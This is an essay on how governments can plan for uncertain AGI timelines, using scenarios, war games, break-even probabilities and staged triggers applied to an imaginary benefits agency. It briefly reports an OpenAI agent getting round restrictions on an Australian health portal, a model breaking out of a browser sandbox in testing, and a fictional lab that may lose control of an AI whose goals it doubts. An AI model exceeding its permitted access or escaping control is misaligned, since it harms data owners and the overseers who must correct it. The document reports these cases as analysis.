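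Financial regulators haven't yet gone this far, even for the AI that banks already use. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the UK's House of Commons found that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no AI-specific tests of cyber or market stress, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee wanted tests of market shocks triggered by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026) and accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach. The Bank's deputy governor rejected that description in April (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

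### Running a plan through many futures

A single scenario can miss the one that would break the plan. Robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003, deals with this by testing a plan against many futures at once. It has four main steps:

1. List the aims, the possible plans and the things nobody can predict, and build a model that connects them.
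2. Run each plan through many combinations of the unpredictable things, often thousands, without deciding how likely each combination is.
3. Look for what the failures have in common.
4. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and run it again.

Probability comes in only at the end, when people judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to be worth paying to prevent.

A simple example of a stress test needs only six futures. Suppose a labour ministry wants to support people who lose their jobs to AI, and the payment system takes two years to build. The ministry could start building it when job losses appear in official statistics, or in January 2027. A plan works in a given future if the system is ready before most of the losses happen.

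| AGI arrives at the end of | Most job losses come | Wait, then build | Build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Within a year | Fails | Fails |
| 2027 | Over ten years | Holds | Holds |
| 2032 | Within a year | Fails | Holds |
| 2032 | Over ten years | Holds | Holds |
| 2045 | Within a year | Fails | Holds |
| 2045 | Over ten years | Holds | Holds |

Waiting fails whenever job losses come quickly, whatever the date of AGI. Officials could argue for months about whether AGI will come in 2027 or 2045 without learning anything about this weakness. Building now fails in only one future, so the ministry might look for a cruder system that could be ready in six months, perhaps one that sends payments through the tax office, and test that too. The table leaves out the cost of each plan.

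Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about jobs. They think governments can wait for measurable effects before adjusting support for workers, but only if the benefit systems already exist, because new ones take years to legislate and set up.

More broadly, Sarma and colleagues advise in the 2026 RAND report that planners use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios, not to optimise a plan around particular dates. They want governments to plan for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. Defence planners do this even if they consider the war unlikely, because it is plausible and the consequences would be enormous. The researchers favour investments that would be useful across many futures, such as technical expertise inside government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. They also want forecasters to say how the chance of an event would change under different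 policies, since an official who knows only that the chance is 20% has little basis for deciding what to do.

They go too far in one footnote, where they describe the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 as having "limited operational consequence". For a ministry that needs two years to build something, those three years can determine whether it is ready. Elsewhere they accept that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be finished in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and suggest starting with those that governments can do quickly.

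Language models drafted most of that RAND report. The researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts. They corrected invented citations and outdated facts, and noticed no consistent bias in the errors. Readers may reasonably want more reassurance about bias, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made these models, have a stake in what people believe about AGI. But anyone can check the argument behind the advice about scenarios, and military planners were following that advice long before language models existed.

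### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project uses stories to test one policy proposal at a time. It challenges anyone with an AI policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking "what happens next?" and checks whether the story's world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone in it is already doing what best serves their own interests. For example, if a government keeps a treaty it would gain by breaking, the writer has to explain why.

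The group's main example is a law that makes AI developers liable for the harm their systems cause. The story starts in 2027, in the world of the group's earlier scenario. The fictional company OpenBrain is using an AI called Agent-4 to do research 50 times faster than before, but isn't sure that Agent-4 shares its goals. A Chinese rival is two months behind. Congress passed a strict liability law in 2026, so OpenBrain would have to pay for harm even if it had taken care.

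The liability law barely affects the most important decision in the story, which is whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. If it does, it may lose control of the system, but if it shuts Agent-4 down, its research slows sharply and the rival takes the lead. The law may earlier have stopped some risky products from reaching the public, but Agent-4 is working inside the company and hasn't yet harmed anyone who could sue. A court case could take years, and at 50 times the normal pace, OpenBrain's AI does about eight years' worth of research in two months. If the company then loses control completely, there may be no court left to order damages.

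A supporter of liability can reply that the AI Futures Project chose a story in which the law was bound to look weak. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, the courts survive, and the prospect of paying victims gives companies a strong reason to be careful. Insurers might also have refused to cover OpenBrain long before it built Agent-4. The project accepts that a different view of the danger would call for a different story, and that a law can help without solving everything. For modest policies, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to contrive events to make the policy matter.

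The method has also changed the group's own plans. While writing a story in which the US and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it. A reader commenting on the post noted that political leaders often act on impulse. The method handles this less well, because a story in which everyone follows their incentives may be too orderly.

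### What the exercises have found

Besides testing plans, RAND tests people through its "Day After AGI" games. Players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and must recommend a response to a sudden crisis involving advanced AI (RAND). Girven, writing for the team that runs the games, counted 52 two-hour games using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a game. The players came from government, research and industry. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of simulations.

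*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Because players facing the same crisis were effectively planning for different events, anyone designing such a game should specify what the AI can do and not just call it AGI.

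The other published results are mostly lists of what players wished they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis as priorities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier warning of biological threats, better intelligence, and monitoring of how AI capabilities spread. These requests are sensible, though players are likely to ask for a plan after spending two hours without one.

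The AI Futures Project's tabletop games, which fed into *AI 2027*, instead help a writer find plausible moves. Each player pursues the goals of an assigned role, such as a government or a company, so nobody in the resulting story ignores their own interests for the convenience of the plot. But the games are evidence only of what players think a government would do.

Other groups have published sets of scenarios that planners can use without running a game. RAND published eight about how AGI might change the balance of power between countries. In "Cold War 2", for example, many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain power. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

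In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five scenarios by varying how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. Each scenario has two endings. The "Plateau" scenario illustrates why preparation could still matter if AGI arrives later. In one ending, AI stabilises as a helpful tool. In the other, people remove the safeguards from a freely available model in December 2027, and automated attacks overwhelm small companies and local governments.

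Such scenarios also go out of date quickly. In that one, investment in AI dries up by late 2026, whereas Anthropic's spending commitments alone total hundreds of billions of dollars. The hacking could still happen, but a planner would need to rewrite the events leading up to it.

Canada's government helped run a one-day workshop on AI scenarios in Ottawa in March 2025, with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed five possible situations in 2030. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes these situations, along with the risks and responses below.

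| Scenario for 2030 | Main risk | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls at about its current level | Criminals and others misuse AI | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced AI, short of AGI, that users can mostly control | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more controllable superintelligences | War between AI powers | Cooperate internationally to reduce conflict |
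| One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves everyone |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The organisers chose the five scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks, so the fact that three of them involve superintelligence doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Their main conclusion was that governments should start preparing now for a range of futures that includes AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary.

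Better protection against cyberattacks is useful in the Canadian scenario where AI stalls, in the bad ending of "Plateau" and in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" game. A government could start on it without first deciding when it expects AGI.

### Objections to planning with scenarios

People tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. A detailed story about 2027 can therefore raise someone's estimate of AGI in 2027 without containing any new evidence, even though each added step makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 35% chance of happening. The AI Futures Project admits that its own method risks inflating estimates in this way. As a precaution, participants can write down their probabilities before and after they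 see the scenario. If the average has gone from 10% to 25% and nobody has learned anything new about AI, the planner should keep using 10%.

Planners can also rely too heavily on a single scenario. The AI Futures Project thinks this may be the biggest danger, since even a forecaster's best guess is probably wrong, and it recommends writing several scenarios with different starting points. ECB Banking Supervision came to the same view after seeing how many different weaknesses its banks' scenarios exposed. But each extra scenario takes time, and officials who have to plan for ten of them may end up with a plan too general to act on. Robust decision making helps by reducing a large number of futures to the few conditions that make a plan fail.

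The most serious doubt is whether these exercises lead to better decisions. RAND's reports describe what players recommended, but not whether the advice was right or whether any government followed it. The number of games played measures only the effort put in. After a recession, bank regulators can compare their projected losses with actual ones, but nobody can do that for AGI before it arrives. Exercises could easily have little effect on policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials have historically made little use of forecasts, and that none of AI's many remarkable milestones has led to a dramatic change in policy.

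Defenders can point to smaller benefits that are easier to verify. The AI Futures Project found a gap in its plan for a US–China agreement and could confirm it without waiting for AGI to arrive. A game also takes only two hours, so it can be worthwhile even if it helps only occasionally. Stronger evidence would be fairly easy to collect. A government could ask twenty teams to write plans for early AGI, let half of them play through a scenario before revising their plans, and have outside experts look for flaws without knowing which teams had played.

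## A worked stress test for an early AGI date

Suppose a national agency that pays unemployment benefits wants to know how it would cope if AGI arrived early. The agency and all its figures are imaginary. It receives 50,000 new claims a month and can process 70,000. Before the test, its managers decide that the agency passes if it pays every valid claim within four weeks.

The managers can find the agency's breaking point before anyone mentions AI. The agency could handle a lasting rise in claims of up to 40%. If claims doubled overnight, its backlog would grow by 30,000 a month. It would miss its pass mark after just over two months, when the backlog exceeded four weeks' work, or about 65,000 claims. After a year, new claimants would wait about five months for their money.

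### Three dates for AGI

The managers then write three scenarios, which differ in when AGI-level capability first exists in a laboratory.

| AGI-level capability | 2027–2028 | 2029–2032 | After 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | More fraud and cyberattacks, but few extra claims until late 2028 | Claims double, starting with software, customer service and office administration | Many claimants have no similar job to return to |
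| In the early 2030s | More fraud and cyberattacks, with normal claims | Claims rise by 10–20%, mostly from office jobs | Claims pass the agency's limit within a few years |
| After 2040 | More fraud and cyberattacks, with normal claims | Claims follow the ordinary business cycle | The agency replaces its computers at least once before AGI arrives |

In the 2027 scenario, few employers have the new AI at first, so the agency faces criminals before a wave of claimants. Then it faces both at once, as US states did during the pandemic. Bipartisan Policy Center (2024) describes how overwhelmed state programmes paid workers late while criminals exploited the programmes' outdated computers. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, estimates that criminals stole at least $100 billion.

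Retraining, a common response to job losses, might not help much in this scenario. The AI Futures Project points out that AGI could also do the jobs people retrain for. Claimants would then need benefits for longer, so benefits would cost more even if new claims stopped rising.

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, the agency has time to replace its old systems, but not much to spare. Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023) reports that six US states expected such projects to take two to seven years and cost $35 million to $85 million. An agency that started in 2027 might therefore finish between 2029 and 2034.

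If AGI comes after 2040, an ordinary recession is the more pressing danger. The agency will also have wasted money on any system it designed in 2027 around guesses about AGI.

### The break-even probability

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when to prepare. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the example of ice on a road. Someone can pay a cost *C* for protection, or do nothing and lose *L* if ice forms. If the chance of ice is *p*, doing nothing costs *p* × *L* on average. Protection is therefore cheaper when

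*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

The ratio of cost to loss is the break-even probability. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which the cost is a tenth of the loss, so the user should act whenever the chance of the event is above 10%. Applying this rule requires a probability. Someone with only a yes-or-no forecast can act only when it predicts the event, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* explains. A planner who has only the headline "AGI in 2027" is in the same position.

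The agency considers three measures against the 2027 scenario.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security upgrade | $6 million | $200 million | 3% |
| Reserve capacity to process claims | $60 million | $300 million | 20% |
| Rebuilding every job in the agency around AGI | $200 million | $250 million | 80% |

Suppose credible estimates of this scenario's probability, drawn from markets, surveys and independent forecasters, range from 5% to 50%. The security upgrade is worth buying now even at 5%, because it would cost $6 million and save an average of $10 million. The rebuild can wait even at 50%, because it would cost $200 million and save an average of $125 million. Only the decision about reserve capacity depends on which estimate the managers believe.

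The managers should check the loss figures as carefully as the forecasts. The $300 million estimate depends on AGI leading to a surge in claims. If AGI has only a 50% chance of causing one, because employers might adopt AI slowly, the average loss avoided falls to $150 million and the break-even probability rises to 40%. Reserve capacity would also help in a recession. If that benefit is worth $10 million on average, the break-even probability falls from the original 20% to about 17%.

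### Expected cost and regret

Suppose the managers settle on a 10% chance of the 2027 scenario, including the surge in claims. They still have to decide what to minimise. The table shows the costs in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Cost if the surge comes | Cost if it doesn't | Average cost at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the reserve now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 300 | 0 | 30 | 240 |

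Waiting has the lower expected cost, at $30 million against $60 million for building the reserve. Regret is the difference between what a choice costs and what the best choice would have cost. If the agency waits and the surge comes, it loses $300 million instead of spending $60 million, so its regret is $240 million. If it builds the reserve and no surge comes, its regret is $60 million. A manager who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would build the reserve.

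Averages make most sense for repeated decisions. Someone who protects a road against ice every winter will pay close to the average cost over time, but the agency faces this surge once at most. Even for repeated events, Stephenson (2025) calculates the spread of total losses as well as their average. A public agency also has good reason to worry about the worst case, because decisions that are good on average don't help people who can't pay their rent.

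But minimising regret ignores probability. With two choices like these, it means preparing whenever the cost is less than half the loss, which is the same as assuming a 50% chance of a surge, whatever the evidence. The agency would build the reserve even if the chance were one in a thousand. Managers should therefore use this rule only for scenarios they have already judged plausible, and should admit that they are paying extra for insurance.

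### A cheap first stage

The agency can avoid much of this choice by building the reserve in two stages. Building all of it takes 18 months. In the first stage, the agency could spend $12 million to write a simpler claim form, sign contracts for extra computing power and train a small team to teach new staff. The remaining work would take three months and cost $48 million, and the agency would do it only if an agreed trigger occurred.

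With a perfect trigger, the average cost at a 10% probability is 12 + 0.1 × 48, or $16.8 million. The largest regret is $12 million, the price of a first stage that turns out to be unnecessary. Staging then beats both building now and waiting, on average cost and on largest regret.

Real triggers are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one misses a quarter of surges and gives a false alarm in one in ten cases where no surge comes. The table compares average costs in millions of dollars.

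| Chance of a surge | Wait | Build now | Two stages with an imperfect trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 60 | 22 |
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 27 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 | 38 |
| 50% | 150 | 60 | 70 |

The two-stage plan is cheapest on average for any probability of early AGI between about 9% and 41%, so most of the disagreement between forecasters doesn't affect this decision. Forecasters with probabilities outside that range would still choose differently, though at 5% the two-stage plan costs only $7 million more than waiting.

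Staging doesn't suit someone who only wants to minimize the largest possible regret. If the trigger misses a surge, the agency has spent $12 million and still loses $300 million, a regret of $252 million, which is slightly worse than if it had never prepared. The case for staging therefore depends on how reliable the trigger is.

### How much warning a trigger gives

A trigger helps only if it leaves the agency enough time to act. CoastAdapt, an Australian guide for coastal planners, uses the example of a seawall. The threshold is reached when the sea comes over the existing wall, but planners have to decide on a new one much earlier because large structures take so long to build.

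The agency could finish the reserve once new claims have been at least 25% above the previous year's level for two months running. It publishes each month's claims figures about two weeks after the month ends.

If claims rise by 5,000 every month, they pass the trigger in the third and fourth months. The figures come out four and a half months after the rise began, and the agency misses its pass mark at about eight and a half months. That gives it four months' warning for three months of work, so the trigger succeeds with one month to spare.

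If claims double overnight, the trigger fails even if the figures are accurate. The two months of figures come out after two and a half months, when the agency has already missed its pass mark and the reserve is still three months away.

Without the first stage, the trigger would come too late in both cases, because four months' warning is not enough for an 18-month project. The agency's $12 million mainly shortens the wait for the rest of the project.

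California already publishes data of this kind. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts benefit claims by how many tasks in the claimant's last job AI could do. It finds no statewide surge up to May 2026 in claims from the most exposed quarter of scores, which covers jobs such as software development and customer service. Claims did rise among graduates in exposed jobs and in the San Francisco Bay Area. They also jumped after large layoffs that were plausibly due to AI, so such losses can show up in the data.

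California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows in its latest update, for October, that claims from the most exposed jobs fell by 1.3% to about 49,800 a month. That figure is a three-month average, which smooths out random changes but reacts slowly. If the imaginary agency used such an average, it would have about three months' warning of a gradual rise instead of four, leaving no time to spare.

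Whether a trigger goes off can also depend on small details. In California's September update, claims from exposed jobs rose slightly after seasonal adjustment, while the unadjusted average fell by 4.4%. An agency that hadn't specified which figure to use could have argued for either result.

Claims data also exclude people who never qualify for benefits, including the self-employed and many young workers without enough past earnings. Lower employment among young workers in exposed jobs might suggest that companies are responding to AI by hiring fewer graduates. If so, the damage could be serious before claims rise much. Hyman told Route Fifty that the findings are "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response" (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026).

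That caution matters most for policies aimed specifically at AI, because the data can't prove why anyone lost a job. It matters less for claims-processing capacity, because the agency has to pay claimants on time whether they lost their jobs to AI or to a recession.

### A dangerous capability before AGI

For the security upgrade, waiting for AGI would be a mistake. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating. A model qualifies if it can do either of the following:

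- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help;
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the computer hosting it. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI tested Astra without the restrictions that ordinary users face. The results are OpenAI's own, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a danger that makes its product harder to release.

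The definition of "Critical" doesn't require a model to learn a new job, run a laboratory or match people at most cognitive work, so Astra could reach it while people still disagreed about whether any system was AGI. The attacks the upgrade is meant to stop are therefore more likely than AGI by 2027, and the agency should compare the 3% break-even probability with the chance of those attacks.

The danger isn't limited to criminals. In an earlier incident, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got round restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records and that its models had taken actions the company did not intend.

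According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's systems failed to detect the breach, and OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September. An agency that planned to improve its security after its first AI break-in could have gone about three months without knowing about it.

Announcements from AI companies don't give much warning either. OpenAI first said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Most government agencies can't even choose a supplier in that time.

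A lower threshold would have helped more. OpenAI released its first model with the next rating down, "High", in February 2026. An agency that had used that rating as its trigger would have had nearly seven months before Astra's release. Now that OpenAI has passed both thresholds, the agency should start the security upgrade without waiting for another trigger.

Astra's safeguards are another reason to avoid the full rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may flag legitimate work as misuse and stop it, including work unrelated to security. An agency that had rebuilt every job around such a model would need enough trained people to keep paying claimants when the safeguards stopped the model's work.

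### Choosing triggers that people will act on

Planners for floods and rising seas have used triggers for years. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* judges them partly by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable and convincing. These aims often conflict. For example, a jump in claims is harder to dispute than a new AI test result, but it comes later.

The agency can deal with this by linking early signals to cheap actions and convincing signals to expensive ones. The thresholds below are suggestions.

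| Signal | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | An independent tester finds that AI completes two-week software projects at 80% success | Review all three scenarios within a month |
| AI research | Outside evaluators confirm that AI does over half the research at a leading lab | Review the plan every month instead of every year |
| Layoffs | Three of the country's 20 largest office employers cut over 5% of their staff in one quarter and cite AI | Start hiring reserve staff |
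| New claims | Seasonally adjusted claims are at least 25% above last year's level for two months running | Finish building the reserve |
| Payment times | The average wait passes three weeks | Switch to the simpler claim form |

Companies often announce cuts before staff leave, so the layoffs trigger could help with a sudden surge that the claims figures would miss. Better data may not come soon. A US bill would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the government, but World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the bill has stalled in Congress.

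CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reports that another US bill, proposed by Senator Ron Wyden, would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks, twice the usual maximum, if unemployment reached 8.5%. An automatic trigger like this avoids a long debate during a crisis. But the agency should have finished building the system that pays the benefits before unemployment gets that high.

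Sarma and colleagues caution against treating milestones as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, because past ones, such as AI passing professional exams, barely changed policy. They say thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI passes them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They would instead use indicators to guide regular reviews.

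Sarma and colleagues' caution is a strong argument against a rule such as "nationalise the labs when AI passes this test". It is a weaker argument against the agency's triggers, which start small actions that its own managers can authorise. Most of the milestones those researchers mention also had no action or budget attached, so we should not be surprised that little happened when AI passed them.

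OpenAI's Critical threshold is a partial counterexample. The company had defined the threshold in advance and linked it to stronger safeguards, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened them. But the threshold wasn't the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the attack on Hugging Face also made the work more urgent. OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and decided that its own safeguards were good enough.

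To make its triggers harder to ignore, the agency could release the money for the next stage by default 30 days after a trigger occurs, unless the director publishes a reason to withhold it. The director could still use judgement, but the agency would not fail to act by accident. The Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions, in a guide to this kind of planning, lists flexibility as both a strength and a potential pitfall. The danger for the agency is that each new director will make the threshold a little harder to reach.

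### Whether over-preparing is the cheaper mistake

Supporters of early preparation often argue that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both sides of this dispute. If AGI arrives early and governments aren't ready, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards and regulation could become chaotic. If governments prepare now and AGI arrives in 2050, they will merely have trained experts and built ways to test AI earlier than necessary, and both would be useful anyway.

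The pandemic supports this argument in the case of benefit systems. US states with modern computers started new programmes faster than those with old ones, according to Nextgov's *Legacy tech hindered delivery of unemployment benefits during the pandemic, IG finds* (2021). The states didn't need to predict a pandemic to benefit from the investment.

Critics reply that money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. They add that the argument can justify almost any spending if the catastrophe is large enough.

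The imaginary agency already has plenty of problems it could spend the reserve on. Raderman writes in *AI isn't really stealing jobs yet* that the average US state still misses federal targets for paying benefits quickly and accurately, and that 16% of payments contained errors in 2024. Suppose spending the reserve's $60 million on problems like these would produce $90 million in value. The true cost of the reserve is then $90 million, and its break-even probability rises from 20% to 30%.

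False alarms have a cost too, because people may ignore the next warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add this to the weather forecasters' rule by including the chance *q* that people act on a warning. The average cost after a warning is then

*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*

If a warning means a 50% chance of a surge and the agency always builds the reserve, the cost is $60 million. If earlier false alarms lead the agency to act on only 60% of warnings, the average cost rises to $96 million (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 150).

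Whether it is worse to under-prepare or over-prepare depends on the measure. Under-preparing is clearly the more expensive mistake for the security upgrade, where the possible loss is 33 times the cost. For the full rebuild, over-preparing is worse, because the agency could waste $200 million to avoid a regret of only $50 million. People who treat "preparing for AGI" as a single choice are likely to disagree even when they would make the same decision about each measure.

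### A checklist for other planners

1. **Describe the event.** Specify what the AI can do, who has it and what happens to your organisation. Don't just write "AGI".
2. **Choose a pass mark before the test,** such as paying every claimant within four weeks, and calculate what would make you miss it.
3. **Write at least three scenarios** with early, middle and late dates. For each one, list what you would face and in which year.
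4. **List specific measures.** If nobody can say who would do what on Monday morning, it isn't a measure yet.
5. **Calculate each break-even probability.** Include what else the money could do, any benefit without AGI, and the chance that the measure doesn't work.
6. **Compare it with the range of credible forecasts.** Act now if it is below the whole range and wait if it is above. Make sure the forecasts are for the event that would cause the loss.
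7. **If it falls inside the range, calculate expected cost and largest regret.** If they disagree, decide openly how much extra you will pay for insurance.
8. **Look for a cheap first stage** that shortens the remaining work.
9. **Time each trigger.** Add up the delays in collecting data, making a decision and finishing the work. If the total is longer than the warning, choose an earlier trigger or start now.
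10. **Give each trigger an exact data source, a threshold, an owner, a budget and a default action.** Decide in advance what would cancel it.
11. **Rehearse a missed trigger and a false alarm.** Check that you could recover from both.
12. **Set the next review date,** and update the prices, forecasts and AI test results before you meet.
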